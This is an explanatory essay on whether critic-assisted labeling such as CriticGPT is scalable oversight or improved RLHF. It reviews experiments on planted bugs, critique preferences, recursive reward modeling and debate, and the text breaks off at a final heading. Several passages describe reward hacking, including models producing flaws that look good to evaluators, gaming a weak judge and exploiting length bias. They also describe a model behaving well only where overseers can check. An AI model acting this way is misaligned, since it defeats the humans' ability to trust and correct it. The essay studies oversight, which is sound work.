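# Is critic-assisted labeling scalable oversight or just better reinforcement learning from human feedback?

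## What critic-assisted labeling is and what "scalable oversight" means

Critic-assisted labeling is a way of collecting human judgments about AI output. Companies that build language models pay people, known as labelers, to rate, compare or correct the models' answers, and they train the models on the results. In critic-assisted labeling, a second model, the critic, reads a question and an answer and writes comments on flaws in the answer, which the labeler sees before judging it. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in June 2024. It comments mainly on computer code.

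Developers of such critics describe their work as "scalable oversight", which roughly means keeping people able to supervise AI as it becomes more capable. A sceptic could reply that the labelers are doing the same job as before with a better tool for finding errors. Who is right depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "scalable oversight" means, because the phrase has had two meanings for most of its history.

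### How labels train a model

The training method in question is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn a model that merely predicts text into an assistant whose answers people approve of. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from people's choices:

1. They sample several answers to the same prompt from the current model.
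2. Labelers compare the answers and say which is better.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and the fitting adjusts it until the answers that labelers preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. They train the original model, called the policy at this stage, by reinforcement learning: it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

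*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the arrangement as separating learning what to achieve (step 3) from learning how to achieve it (step 4). In practice, a person no longer has to score every attempt the policy makes, and a fairly small number of human comparisons guides a great deal of training.

The critic is added at step 2, after the answers are sampled and before the labeler compares them. The other steps can stay the same. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT through much the same pipeline, with critiques in place of answers. The reason to help labelers at this step, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), is that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become more subtle, which makes the comparison the method depends on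 harder.

### Why a labeler's mistake earns a reward

Nothing in step 3 refers to whether an answer is correct. The reward model has only the labelers' choices to go on. A common way of fitting it is to assume that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to one.

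McAleese and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path started with the characters "/safedir". This looks right but is insecure, because a path into another directory called "/safedir2" starts with the same characters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that labelers compare this answer with a correct but clumsier one, and 70% of them miss the flaw and prefer the neater code. The formula reproduces that split only if the insecure answer scores about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 70/30) higher than the secure one. Step 4 then pushes the policy towards insecure code like this. If the labelers had erred at random, their votes would have been closer to even and the push would have been weak, so the damage comes from mistakes that labelers share. In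 *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that a model might learn solutions that "look good to the evaluator" while containing systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

In another well-known failure of RLHF, the labelers are right but the reward model learns their preferences badly. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model went up during training while its true score in the game collapsed. In principle, researchers can fix this by collecting feedback throughout training, so that people see the agent's new tricks and mark them down. But this works only if people can recognize the tricks. If labelers overlook a security hole in the first round of feedback, they will probably overlook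 it in the tenth, and more labels of the same quality will only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model. Critics are meant to help labelers notice flaws like this.

### From costly feedback to work beyond human judgment

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the problem was that some results take too long to evaluate properly every time. The running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would ideally reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues therefore asked how to get the most out of a limited "oversight budget".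 Their main suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether the agent learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward.

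In the robot example, a trustworthy human verdict is available but impractical to obtain often. Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) took up tasks where no such verdict can reasonably be obtained. It called these tasks "beyond human scale". Its examples were economic policy and the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor take in enough information to tell whether somebody else has done it well. A month later, Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would "scale to agents with superhuman performance". Between 2016 and 2018, the meaning of "scalable" had shifted from handling a growing number of human judgments to handling the growing ability of the system being judged.

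Later definitions mostly follow the 2018 concern while citing the 2016 paper. Saunders and colleagues describe the problem of scalable oversight as how to give feedback on tasks that are "difficult for humans to evaluate". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, go further, defining it as supervising systems that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand". They add that the supervision must stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as the study of techniques for "less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones", so the overseer need not be a person.

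The older meaning is still in use. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define scalable oversight in terms of "limited resources and bandwidth", and then treat superhuman systems as one source of the difficulty. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both sources of the problem, the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a new form of the 2016 problem. They argue that the volume of AI-written code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand.

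### A broad sense and a strict one

"Scalable oversight" has two senses that matter in the dispute about critics. In the broad sense, it is any method that helps people judge model output more accurately. In the strict sense, it is a method that lets people supervise work they could not judge unaided, and that keeps working as models improve. A method might meet only one of these two strict requirements. For example, a critic might help today's labelers judge code they could not evaluate alone, but become useless or misleading with the next generation of models.

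Almost any useful critic counts as scalable oversight in the broad sense, and so would a checklist or a second labeler. But people who work on critics use both senses, sometimes within a page. McAleese and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight is needed more than ever, and define it broadly as any methods that "can help humans to correctly evaluate model output". A few sentences later, they call for methods that reward the right behavior in AI systems "even as they become much smarter than us". Leike (2024), who helped lead this line of work at OpenAI, also defines the term broadly in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as "trying to train the AIs to help us supervise". Yet the talk is about a time when people can no longer answer the questions that labelers answer now.

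Someone who hopes to build a method for scalable oversight in the strict sense may reasonably start with one that fits only the broad sense, on tasks where people can check the results. Saunders and colleagues did so with summaries of short texts, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summarization "is not actually a difficult task", since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. But because the two senses share a name, readers can mistake a result in the broad sense for one in the strict sense.

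The phrase "could not judge unaided" is also ambiguous about who is judging and how reliably. According to McAleese and colleagues, language models had by 2024 become too good for typical people to "consistently evaluate their output without help". A few weeks later Leike, a co-author of the paper, told an audience that "humans are not actually weak supervisors" at present, because people hired to look at chatbot answers can usually tell whether an answer is good. The two statements are compatible only because "usually" is a weaker standard than "consistently". A labeler who catches most bad answers but regularly misses a few can be described as a competent judge who makes mistakes or as someone working past their limits, and the two descriptions lead to quite different views of what a critic is for.

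### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Critics descend from two proposals for achieving scalable oversight in the strict sense. The first, amplification, uses AI assistants to build an overseer more capable than the unaided person, and repeats this as the assistants improve. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, a person H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the current model X answer these, and H combines the results into a final answer. The developers then train X to predict the answers that H and the copies would give together. At first X answers at random, so it learns only from questions H can answer alone. Once X can handle those, H and several copies of X can answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns in turn. The hope is that the team always stays slightly more capable than X alone, so that X can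 keep learning from it. Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written program played the part of the person, so the experiments don't show whether real people can break real problems into pieces in this way.

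Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, applies the same idea to evaluation. Developers train a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modeling on a task that people can evaluate. A₁ then helps people evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂. Developers fit A₂'s reward model to these assisted judgments, A₂ helps people evaluate A₃, and so on. For example, reading a whole novel for every training example would be impractical when training an agent to write fantasy novels, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book. The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also depends on the assistant's task being narrower than the task it helps with. Leike and colleagues left open whether A₁'s mistakes would grow as they passed into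 A₂'s training or whether the training could reduce them.

A critic fits this scheme easily because it is an assistant trained on human feedback for the narrow task of finding flaws. McAleese and colleagues call their approach "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and say they do not know whether critique can be used for the later steps.

### Three claims about critics

Three claims about critic-assisted labeling appear to compete. The first is that critics are a first step of oversight in the strict sense, the start of a series of assistants that will eventually let people supervise work they could not judge by themselves. The second is that critics are quality control for ordinary human feedback, catching errors that a competent labeler would have caught with more time, attention or familiarity with some programming library. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT supports both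 readings, presenting the model as a step towards evaluating "advanced AI systems" and as a way to "help humans produce better RLHF data for GPT‑4". The third claim is that work on critics is mainly capabilities research, meaning that its main effect is to make models able to do more, whatever its stated purpose.

The first two claims can both be true of one system at different times, depending on how hard the work is for the person judging it. When a critic reviews twenty lines of Python for an experienced programmer, it catches mistakes the programmer could have found but might have missed. When the program is too large for anyone to read, any help the same critic still provides is with something the programmer could not have judged alone.

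The claim about capabilities can be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns the effects of the work and leaves open how the critic helps the labeler. McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which aims to improve the human judge, from self-correction, in which a model uses critiques to improve its own answers. The two differ in intent, but Saunders and colleagues trained models to do both, and even a critic whose comments go only to labelers is meant to improve the labels that developers use to train a model that writes better code.

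## The CriticGPT experiment and what it measured

Supporters of all three claims can cite the same experiment. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on programming requests from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, and had experienced labelers compare its critiques with human ones. The experiment mostly measured which critiques people preferred and which bugs the critiques mentioned. Concluding that the critiques lead to better labels, or to better models trained on those labels, requires at least one more inference.

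### Planting bugs to create an answer key

Training a critic on human feedback requires people who can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard for the same reason that judging the code is hard. A labeler who has missed a flaw in a program won't notice that a critique missed it too, and may have no way of checking an obscure complaint. Many answers also contain no serious flaw, so a critic learns little from them. McAleese and colleagues avoided these problems by paying labelers to insert bugs into the code first, a step they call "tampering", so that those labelers would know what a good critique should mention.

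ChatGPT made the "/safedir" mistake, checking only whether a file path starts with the right characters, by itself, but a labeler could have planted the same flaw by replacing the proper check in a correct answer with the weaker one. The labeler would then describe the flaw in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They would also run an existing critic on the altered program and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. Over several months of data collection, the team twice gave labelers a newer critic to test their bugs against.

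The same labeler then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one assembled from the labeler's own bug descriptions. The labeler scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and how good it was overall. Labelers tended to overrate their own critiques, though they occasionally acknowledged that a model's was better.

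The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF method. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model as ChatGPT and received less compute after pretraining.

The finished system also searches for a good critique instead of writing just one. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to begin by quoting a passage, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model extend each of these with another quotation, again in four different ways. The opening round yields four candidates and each of three further rounds yields eight, which makes 28. The search picks the candidate with the highest value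 of

reward model score + b × number of quoted passages,

where b is a bonus for length. Raising b gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also contain more nitpicks and imaginary ones. At the standard setting, critiques commented on four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which setting would be best for collecting labels.

CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" code shows both sides of this trade-off. It correctly warned that a similarly named directory would defeat the check, and recommended a function that performs the check correctly. A labeler has to act on that comment but discount another, which objected that the program opened the file only for reading, because nobody had asked for a function that writes files.

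### What labelers preferred, and on which bugs

The researchers tested critics on two sets of flawed code. One was a held-out set of inserted bugs, and the other, "Human Detected Bugs", consisted of ChatGPT's own mistakes in answers that a labeler had earlier marked down with a clear explanation. For comparison, labelers wrote critiques of the same programs without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other labelers then rated the critiques. They saw a description of the known bug but did not know who or what had written each critique.

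| Comparison | Test set | Preference for the critique named first |
|---|---|---|
| Model against unaided person | Inserted bugs | over 80% |
| CriticGPT against unaided person | Detected bugs | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against unaided person | Detected bugs | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Detected bugs | 62.7% |

The figure of 63% has caused some confusion, because the paper's abstract gives it for model critiques against human ones, while OpenAI's announcement gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The paper's data support both statements, since the two results, 62.8% and 62.7%, both round to 63%. The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error either way (60.5% to 65.1% for CriticGPT against people). The more common 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still well above the 50% that would mean no preference. Ties count as half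 a win for each side.

The announcement also opens with the statement that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% in the table, which measures how often another labeler preferred the assisted critique, not how often either group reached the right verdict on the code.

The preference for model critiques over human ones falls from over 80% on the inserted set to 63% on the detected set. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the inserted set favors it. The detected set favors people, since it includes only bugs that a person had already found. In the paper's ratings, these bugs were also easier to catch and less severe. Because no model produced the difficult bugs in the inserted set, and people had found all the natural bugs in the detected set, neither set contains the natural ChatGPT mistakes that labelers overlook, which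 are the ones they most need a critic to catch.

### How much the training added

Even without special training, ChatGPT caught far more inserted bugs than the labelers did when prompted to write critiques. To measure what the training added, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and plotted how often each missed an inserted bug against the computing power used in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then extended the line for prompted ChatGPT and estimated that matching CriticGPT without the extra training would take a model with about 30 times the pretraining computing power.

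That number relies on what the researchers call a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to inserted bugs. Leike told his audience that the test bugs came from the same distribution as the training bugs, so "of course, they're gonna do well". He also called the comparison of preference rates "somewhat unfair", because labelers had instructions about what a critique should look like and ChatGPT did not follow exactly those instructions.

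On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT, meaning that it more often left out a serious problem. It made fewer false complaints, but it had also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Adding the search recovered much of the lost coverage. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so a version with a similar amount is a fairer test of what CriticGPT's training added. Compared with that version, CriticGPT without the search caught more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The training therefore did help with real mistakes, but the results don't show that the benefit there was equivalent to using 30 times the compute.

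### What people added to the critic

In the assisted condition, labelers opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Labelers mostly filtered the comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

Labelers with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than labelers without it, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The labelers improved accuracy, as the joint critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided labelers. CriticGPT alone could also avoid false complaints by writing shorter critiques, but it then missed more real problems. It could not match the teams' combination of coverage and accuracy at any length setting.

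This may be evidence that people still have something to add to a critic that finds more bugs than they do, but some of the gain from assistance may come from having a list of candidate problems to work through. The unaided labelers started with an empty form. McAleese and colleagues thought these labelers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and ranked unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries second and the difficulty of the bugs last. The experiment had no group that received, say, a standard checklist or another person's review, so it can't separate the value of CriticGPT's comments from the value of having something written to start from.

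### How well inserted bugs stand in for real ones

Much of the evidence depends on inserted bugs, which worked well within the study. Labelers agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, although GPT-4 did the rating for this result instead of humans.

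Training on artificially inserted bugs has a mixed record elsewhere. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors trained this way that could score above 90% accuracy in tests, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. The paper attributes the gap to differences between inserted and real bugs, and its remedy is to train on inserted bugs first and then on real ones.

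The rarity of real bugs alone can produce a fall of this size. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the programs in a test are faulty, 90% of its warnings will be right. If only one program in a hundred is faulty, about 8% will be right, though the detector has not changed. This matters for CriticGPT because every program in both of its main test sets contained a known bug. Labelers did count invented bugs, but only in critiques of code that also had a real one. A search that forces the model to start by quoting a passage is poorly suited to correct code, for which the best result is no critique.

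Inserted bugs can also look out of place. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), a paper on testing fuzzers (tools that feed a program unusual inputs until it fails), notes that automatically inserted bugs may use odd variable names or logic that does not fit the rest of the program. A detector can then learn to recognize the insertion instead of the error. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. To check for giveaways, they trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which suggests that the bugs carried no obvious mark. However, McAleese and colleagues concede that the distribution of inserted bugs is "quite different" from that of the bugs ChatGPT produces, and Leike said that making inserted flaws natural is quite difficult. One proposed solution is to train models to insert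 the bugs, since their errors might be closer to those of the model under review.

Researchers still insert bugs deliberately, now in larger programs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants up to ten bugs at a time across the files of machine learning projects, then uses them to train and test AI agents that fix bugs. In one project with ten bugs, a trained agent fixed seven in a single turn, then traced the other three after seeing that performance still fell short. The same model without that training fixed none. CriticGPT's inserted bugs each sat in one short snippet, and *BuggyMLE* shows that they can be spread across a whole project, though this does not make them any more like natural mistakes.

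### The audit of "flawless" answers

In one part of the CriticGPT study, the critic found natural mistakes that a person had missed. The researchers took a large portion of the ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT critique each one without the search. Most of these answers did not involve code, so they were outside the critic's training data. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a labeler reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the labeler reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, other labelers re-rated "flawless" answers without any critique and gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

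The 24% and 6% rates cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques make labelers four times as good at finding missed errors. The 24% is the share of answers downgraded among those CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is the share among "flawless" answers that had not been selected this way. If CriticGPT flagged 200 of 1,000 such answers, labelers would downgrade 48, fewer than the 60 they would downgrade by rating all 1,000 again without help. If it flagged 600, they would downgrade 144. The two approaches lead to the same number of downgrades when CriticGPT flags a quarter of the answers, but McAleese and colleagues do not report what share it flagged.

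The audit used the critic both to choose which answers deserved another look and to help a person see what was wrong with them. Only the second use is critic-assisted labeling. To measure that use separately, the researchers could have sent the flagged answers to two groups of labelers and shown the critiques to only one. If the group without critiques had also downgraded 24% of the answers, the critic would have helped only by selecting answers that needed another look.

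The paper does not describe any independent check of whether the downgrades were correct, so some of the 24% may be cases of over-reliance on the critic. Labelers who read a confident but mistaken complaint may mark down a good answer, and OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing problems the model invented.

Even so, McAleese and colleagues reported that the audit found hundreds of errors in data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. There is fairly good evidence that the critic helps choose which answers to review. When labelers first reviewed the answers whose critiques had the highest reward model scores, they were more likely to find a problem, and the share of invented problems fell. There is much weaker evidence that reading a critique improves a labeler's judgment of a given answer. The researchers tested this directly on programming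 problems with known solutions and had no clear success.

### The missing test of the trained model

Better labels are meant to produce better models, but the experiment did not test whether critic-assisted labels do so. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would collect one set of labels with critics and another without, train a model on each, and compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive. Finding the best balance between missed bugs and invented ones would cost even more, because each setting of the critic would need its own round of labeling and training. They therefore assumed that catching more bugs during labeling would lead to a better model.

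They also note that the assumption could fail because critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. Shared mistakes do the most damage in RLHF, and labelers who all consult the same critic can all repeat its errors. For example, if CriticGPT regularly flagged programs that open files only for reading, and labelers tended to believe it, the labels would push the model away from a harmless practice, perhaps even while labelers caught more real bugs.

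*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) came closer to the missing test with human labelers, though it did not use a critic. The same annotators labeled three comparable batches of answer pairs, and the study measured how much each batch improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they followed a full checking procedure that included search engines, AI assistants and running the code. Differences between the batches could account for up to 0.6 points, which is enough to explain the smallest gain but not the largest. Better-equipped labelers can evidently produce a better reward model. However, a search engine or a test run gives an annotator independent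 evidence, whereas a critic offers claims that the annotator still has to check. The comparison also does not show what a model trained against the reward model would do.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the final model with and without a critic, but used an AI judge in place of people. Their model solved mathematics problems while a weaker model decided whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

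This is encouraging for the assumption behind CriticGPT, with the large reservation that a language model may respond to critiques differently from a person. Kenton and colleagues also found a bias of the kind McAleese and colleagues feared. In early runs the critic's comments kept getting longer, and it won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for longer comments. Kenton and colleagues had to penalize comments over a limit of at most 150 words, whereas CriticGPT's search gives a bonus for each additional passage it criticizes.

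McAleese and colleagues also list limits in the kind of work they studied. The answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the tests included no programs spread over several files. The critic looked for errors it could point to in one place, but serious bugs in real software often arise from the interaction of distant parts. It also commented only once, so labelers could not ask it to explain a complaint, and nobody argued the other side. The rate of nitpicks and invented bugs remained "quite high" even after training. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who describe OpenAI's later code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that this earlier work was not suitable for deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI adds that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the result of an extremely complex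 task.

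## The case that critics are a first step towards supervising superhuman work

Experienced programmers could check most of the code in the CriticGPT experiment without help, but researchers developing such critics expect them to help with much harder work. They argue that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding it, and that critics get better as models do, while people stay about the same. They also argue that a person with a critic's help can judge harder work than before, including the work of a better critic, so the process can repeat.

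### Why checking should be easier than finding

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a language model that writes all the code for a piece of software. A person reading the code will miss many subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input for which that line does the wrong thing, the person only has to check that line with that input.

Saunders and colleagues give another reason to want critiques and not just a score. Suppose a kind of security hole is common but no human knows about it. A model that learns to predict labelers' verdicts will approve code with the hole, because labelers do. A critic that learns to write complaints people can confirm might point the hole out, and people could then verify it. In principle, critics could therefore find flaws that nobody who trained them knew about.

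The premise that evaluation is easier than generation holds in many fields, as *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) points out. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, and committees can also agree because they share blind spots.

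The essay also lists exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. A more worrying exception is code that reviewers are afraid to run because a model may have hidden something malicious in it. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

### One program, two rounds of critique

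Suppose a model writes tens of thousands of lines of software for an online shop, and a labeler has to judge whether it works. A critic flags a possible bug: two customers can buy the same last item, because the program checks the stock in one function and reduces it in another, so a second order can pass the check before the first reduces the stock. The labeler has to read the two functions and decide whether anything prevents this. If nothing does, the program has a serious bug, and the labeler can mark it down without reading the rest.

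Now suppose that the bug appears only when many parts of the program interact, so nobody can confirm it by reading two functions. To prove it, the critic writes a test several hundred lines long that simulates a busy hour at the shop and ends with one item sold twice. Leike raises this kind of case, in which the proof of a bug is itself complicated code that may contain bugs. The labeler therefore gets help from a second critic that looks for mistakes in tests. It objects that the test adds an item to the stock halfway through, so the second sale was legitimate. The labeler has to check whether one line of the test does this. If it does, the labeler dismisses the bug report. If it doesn't, and the second critic has no better objection, the labeler accepts the report and marks down the program.

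In the second round, the labeler has less to check but takes more on trust. A complaint that the labeler can confirm directly proves the program faulty, however unreliable the critic. Without a valid complaint, the labeler can conclude that the program is sound only if the critic would have found any serious bug. In the second round, the labeler accepts a bug report partly because nobody refuted it, so even a complaint against the program depends on a critic having looked hard enough for flaws in the report.

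Leike treats when to trust the assistant as a core open problem. A model may be better than its overseers at identifying which tasks they can check, and may behave well only on those.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each round is easier than the one before. They had 32 graduates work on multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered alone, some saw two other people's answers and reasoning before giving their own, and some also saw two critiques of those answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, and a further round brought it to 94%, a gain of two questions out of 64. Part of the overall gain comes from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among five people answering alone, which Wen and colleagues count as the same effort as the 91% result, reached 82%.

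The results were less clear when a model supplied the answers and critiques, on questions that the model answered better than the participants did. Alone, participants were right 44% of the time in mathematics and 34% in English. Seeing two answers from the larger of two models raised this to 69% and 67%. With the model's critiques added, accuracy was 70% in mathematics and 64% in English, and with critiques of those critiques it was 66% and 72%. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the model's answers. In tests without people, Wen and colleagues also found that models struggled to improve on their first answers by critiquing them. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but so far there is better evidence that critiques of critiques help when humans write them than when AI models do.

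### Critiques as witnesses

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues support the recursion with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it can be very hard to find a route that visits every town on a map exactly once, but it is easy to check a proposed route.

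In the analogy, the person is a polynomial-time computer and the models have unlimited computing power. If the person has to demonstrate answers for a model to copy, they can teach it only problems in P. They can supervise problems in NP if they judge the model's answers instead, because the model does the searching and the person only has to check the result. A critique also works like a witness, a proof the person can check, but it shows that an answer is flawed.

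This extends supervision to answers that the person can't check directly. Suppose that the task is to simplify an electronic circuit with 60 on-off inputs without changing what it does, and a model proposes a smaller circuit. Confirming by brute force that the two circuits always agree would mean trying more than a billion billion combinations of inputs. But if they differ anywhere, a critic can name one combination that shows it, and a person can test that combination in a moment. The person is looking for a case in which

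there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the person finds C invalid.

Problems of this form make up the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, and those in NP belong to the first. Training a model to critique critiques leads to the third level:

there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, there is a rebuttal D that the person can confirm.

Each further round adds a level. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that each level contains problems the previous one does not. If so, a judge of fixed ability can supervise increasingly hard classes of problems.

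The analogy relies on a judge who checks the final claim without error and on models that find a valid critique or rebuttal whenever one exists. Real labelers make mistakes, and a mistake in that final check can reverse the verdict on the original answer. Critics miss things, and the theory does not show whether training would produce critics that search honestly and thoroughly. Some questions may also be hard to break down in this way. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to address climate change, which may raise complex economic questions whose answers may depend on predictions about the climate.

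### The 2022 experiment with summaries

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues tested how much critiques help real labelers. The task was to summarize what a text says about a given topic. They trained a single model to write and critique summaries by imitating examples from labelers, without reinforcement learning.

Labelers then listed as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: those written by the model, honest ones written by people, and ones in which a person had planted a serious flaw that was hard to spot. For each text, different labelers worked with and without help. Those with help saw up to eight critiques from the model, with its estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

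Labelers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of these flaws came from the model's list, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they used. The share of the model's own summaries in which labelers found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but labelers also found serious flaws more often. The model's critiques were, on average, substantially less helpful than those people wrote, so a critic evidently doesn't have to be better than people to be useful to them.

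The misleading summaries give the best evidence because the writer of each one knew what was wrong with it. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic's help. The paper's introduction gives this increase as 50%, although the two rates imply about two-thirds. The writers judged 73% of the unaided labelers' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so help did not make the average critique much less reliable. But more than a quarter of the critiques were invalid in both groups, so the labelers were far from the perfect judge in the complexity analogy, and even with help they missed most of the planted flaws.

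An earlier experiment tested whether critiques helped labelers choose the better of two answers, using the combined judgment of five unaided labelers as the ground truth. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The study also offers some evidence that critiques are no easier to judge than answers. Labelers comparing two critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. This is not decisive, because choosing the more helpful of two critiques may be harder than checking whether one of them is true. The summaries were also easy to judge, so critiques could not have been much easier.

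The claim that critics keep up with models has better support. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different abilities. Labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but in more than 30% of the strongest's. The stronger models still produced helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often. Results on artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, were less consistent. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and do not know whether it would hold if both the critic and the model that writes the answers were trained with reinforcement learning.

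### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

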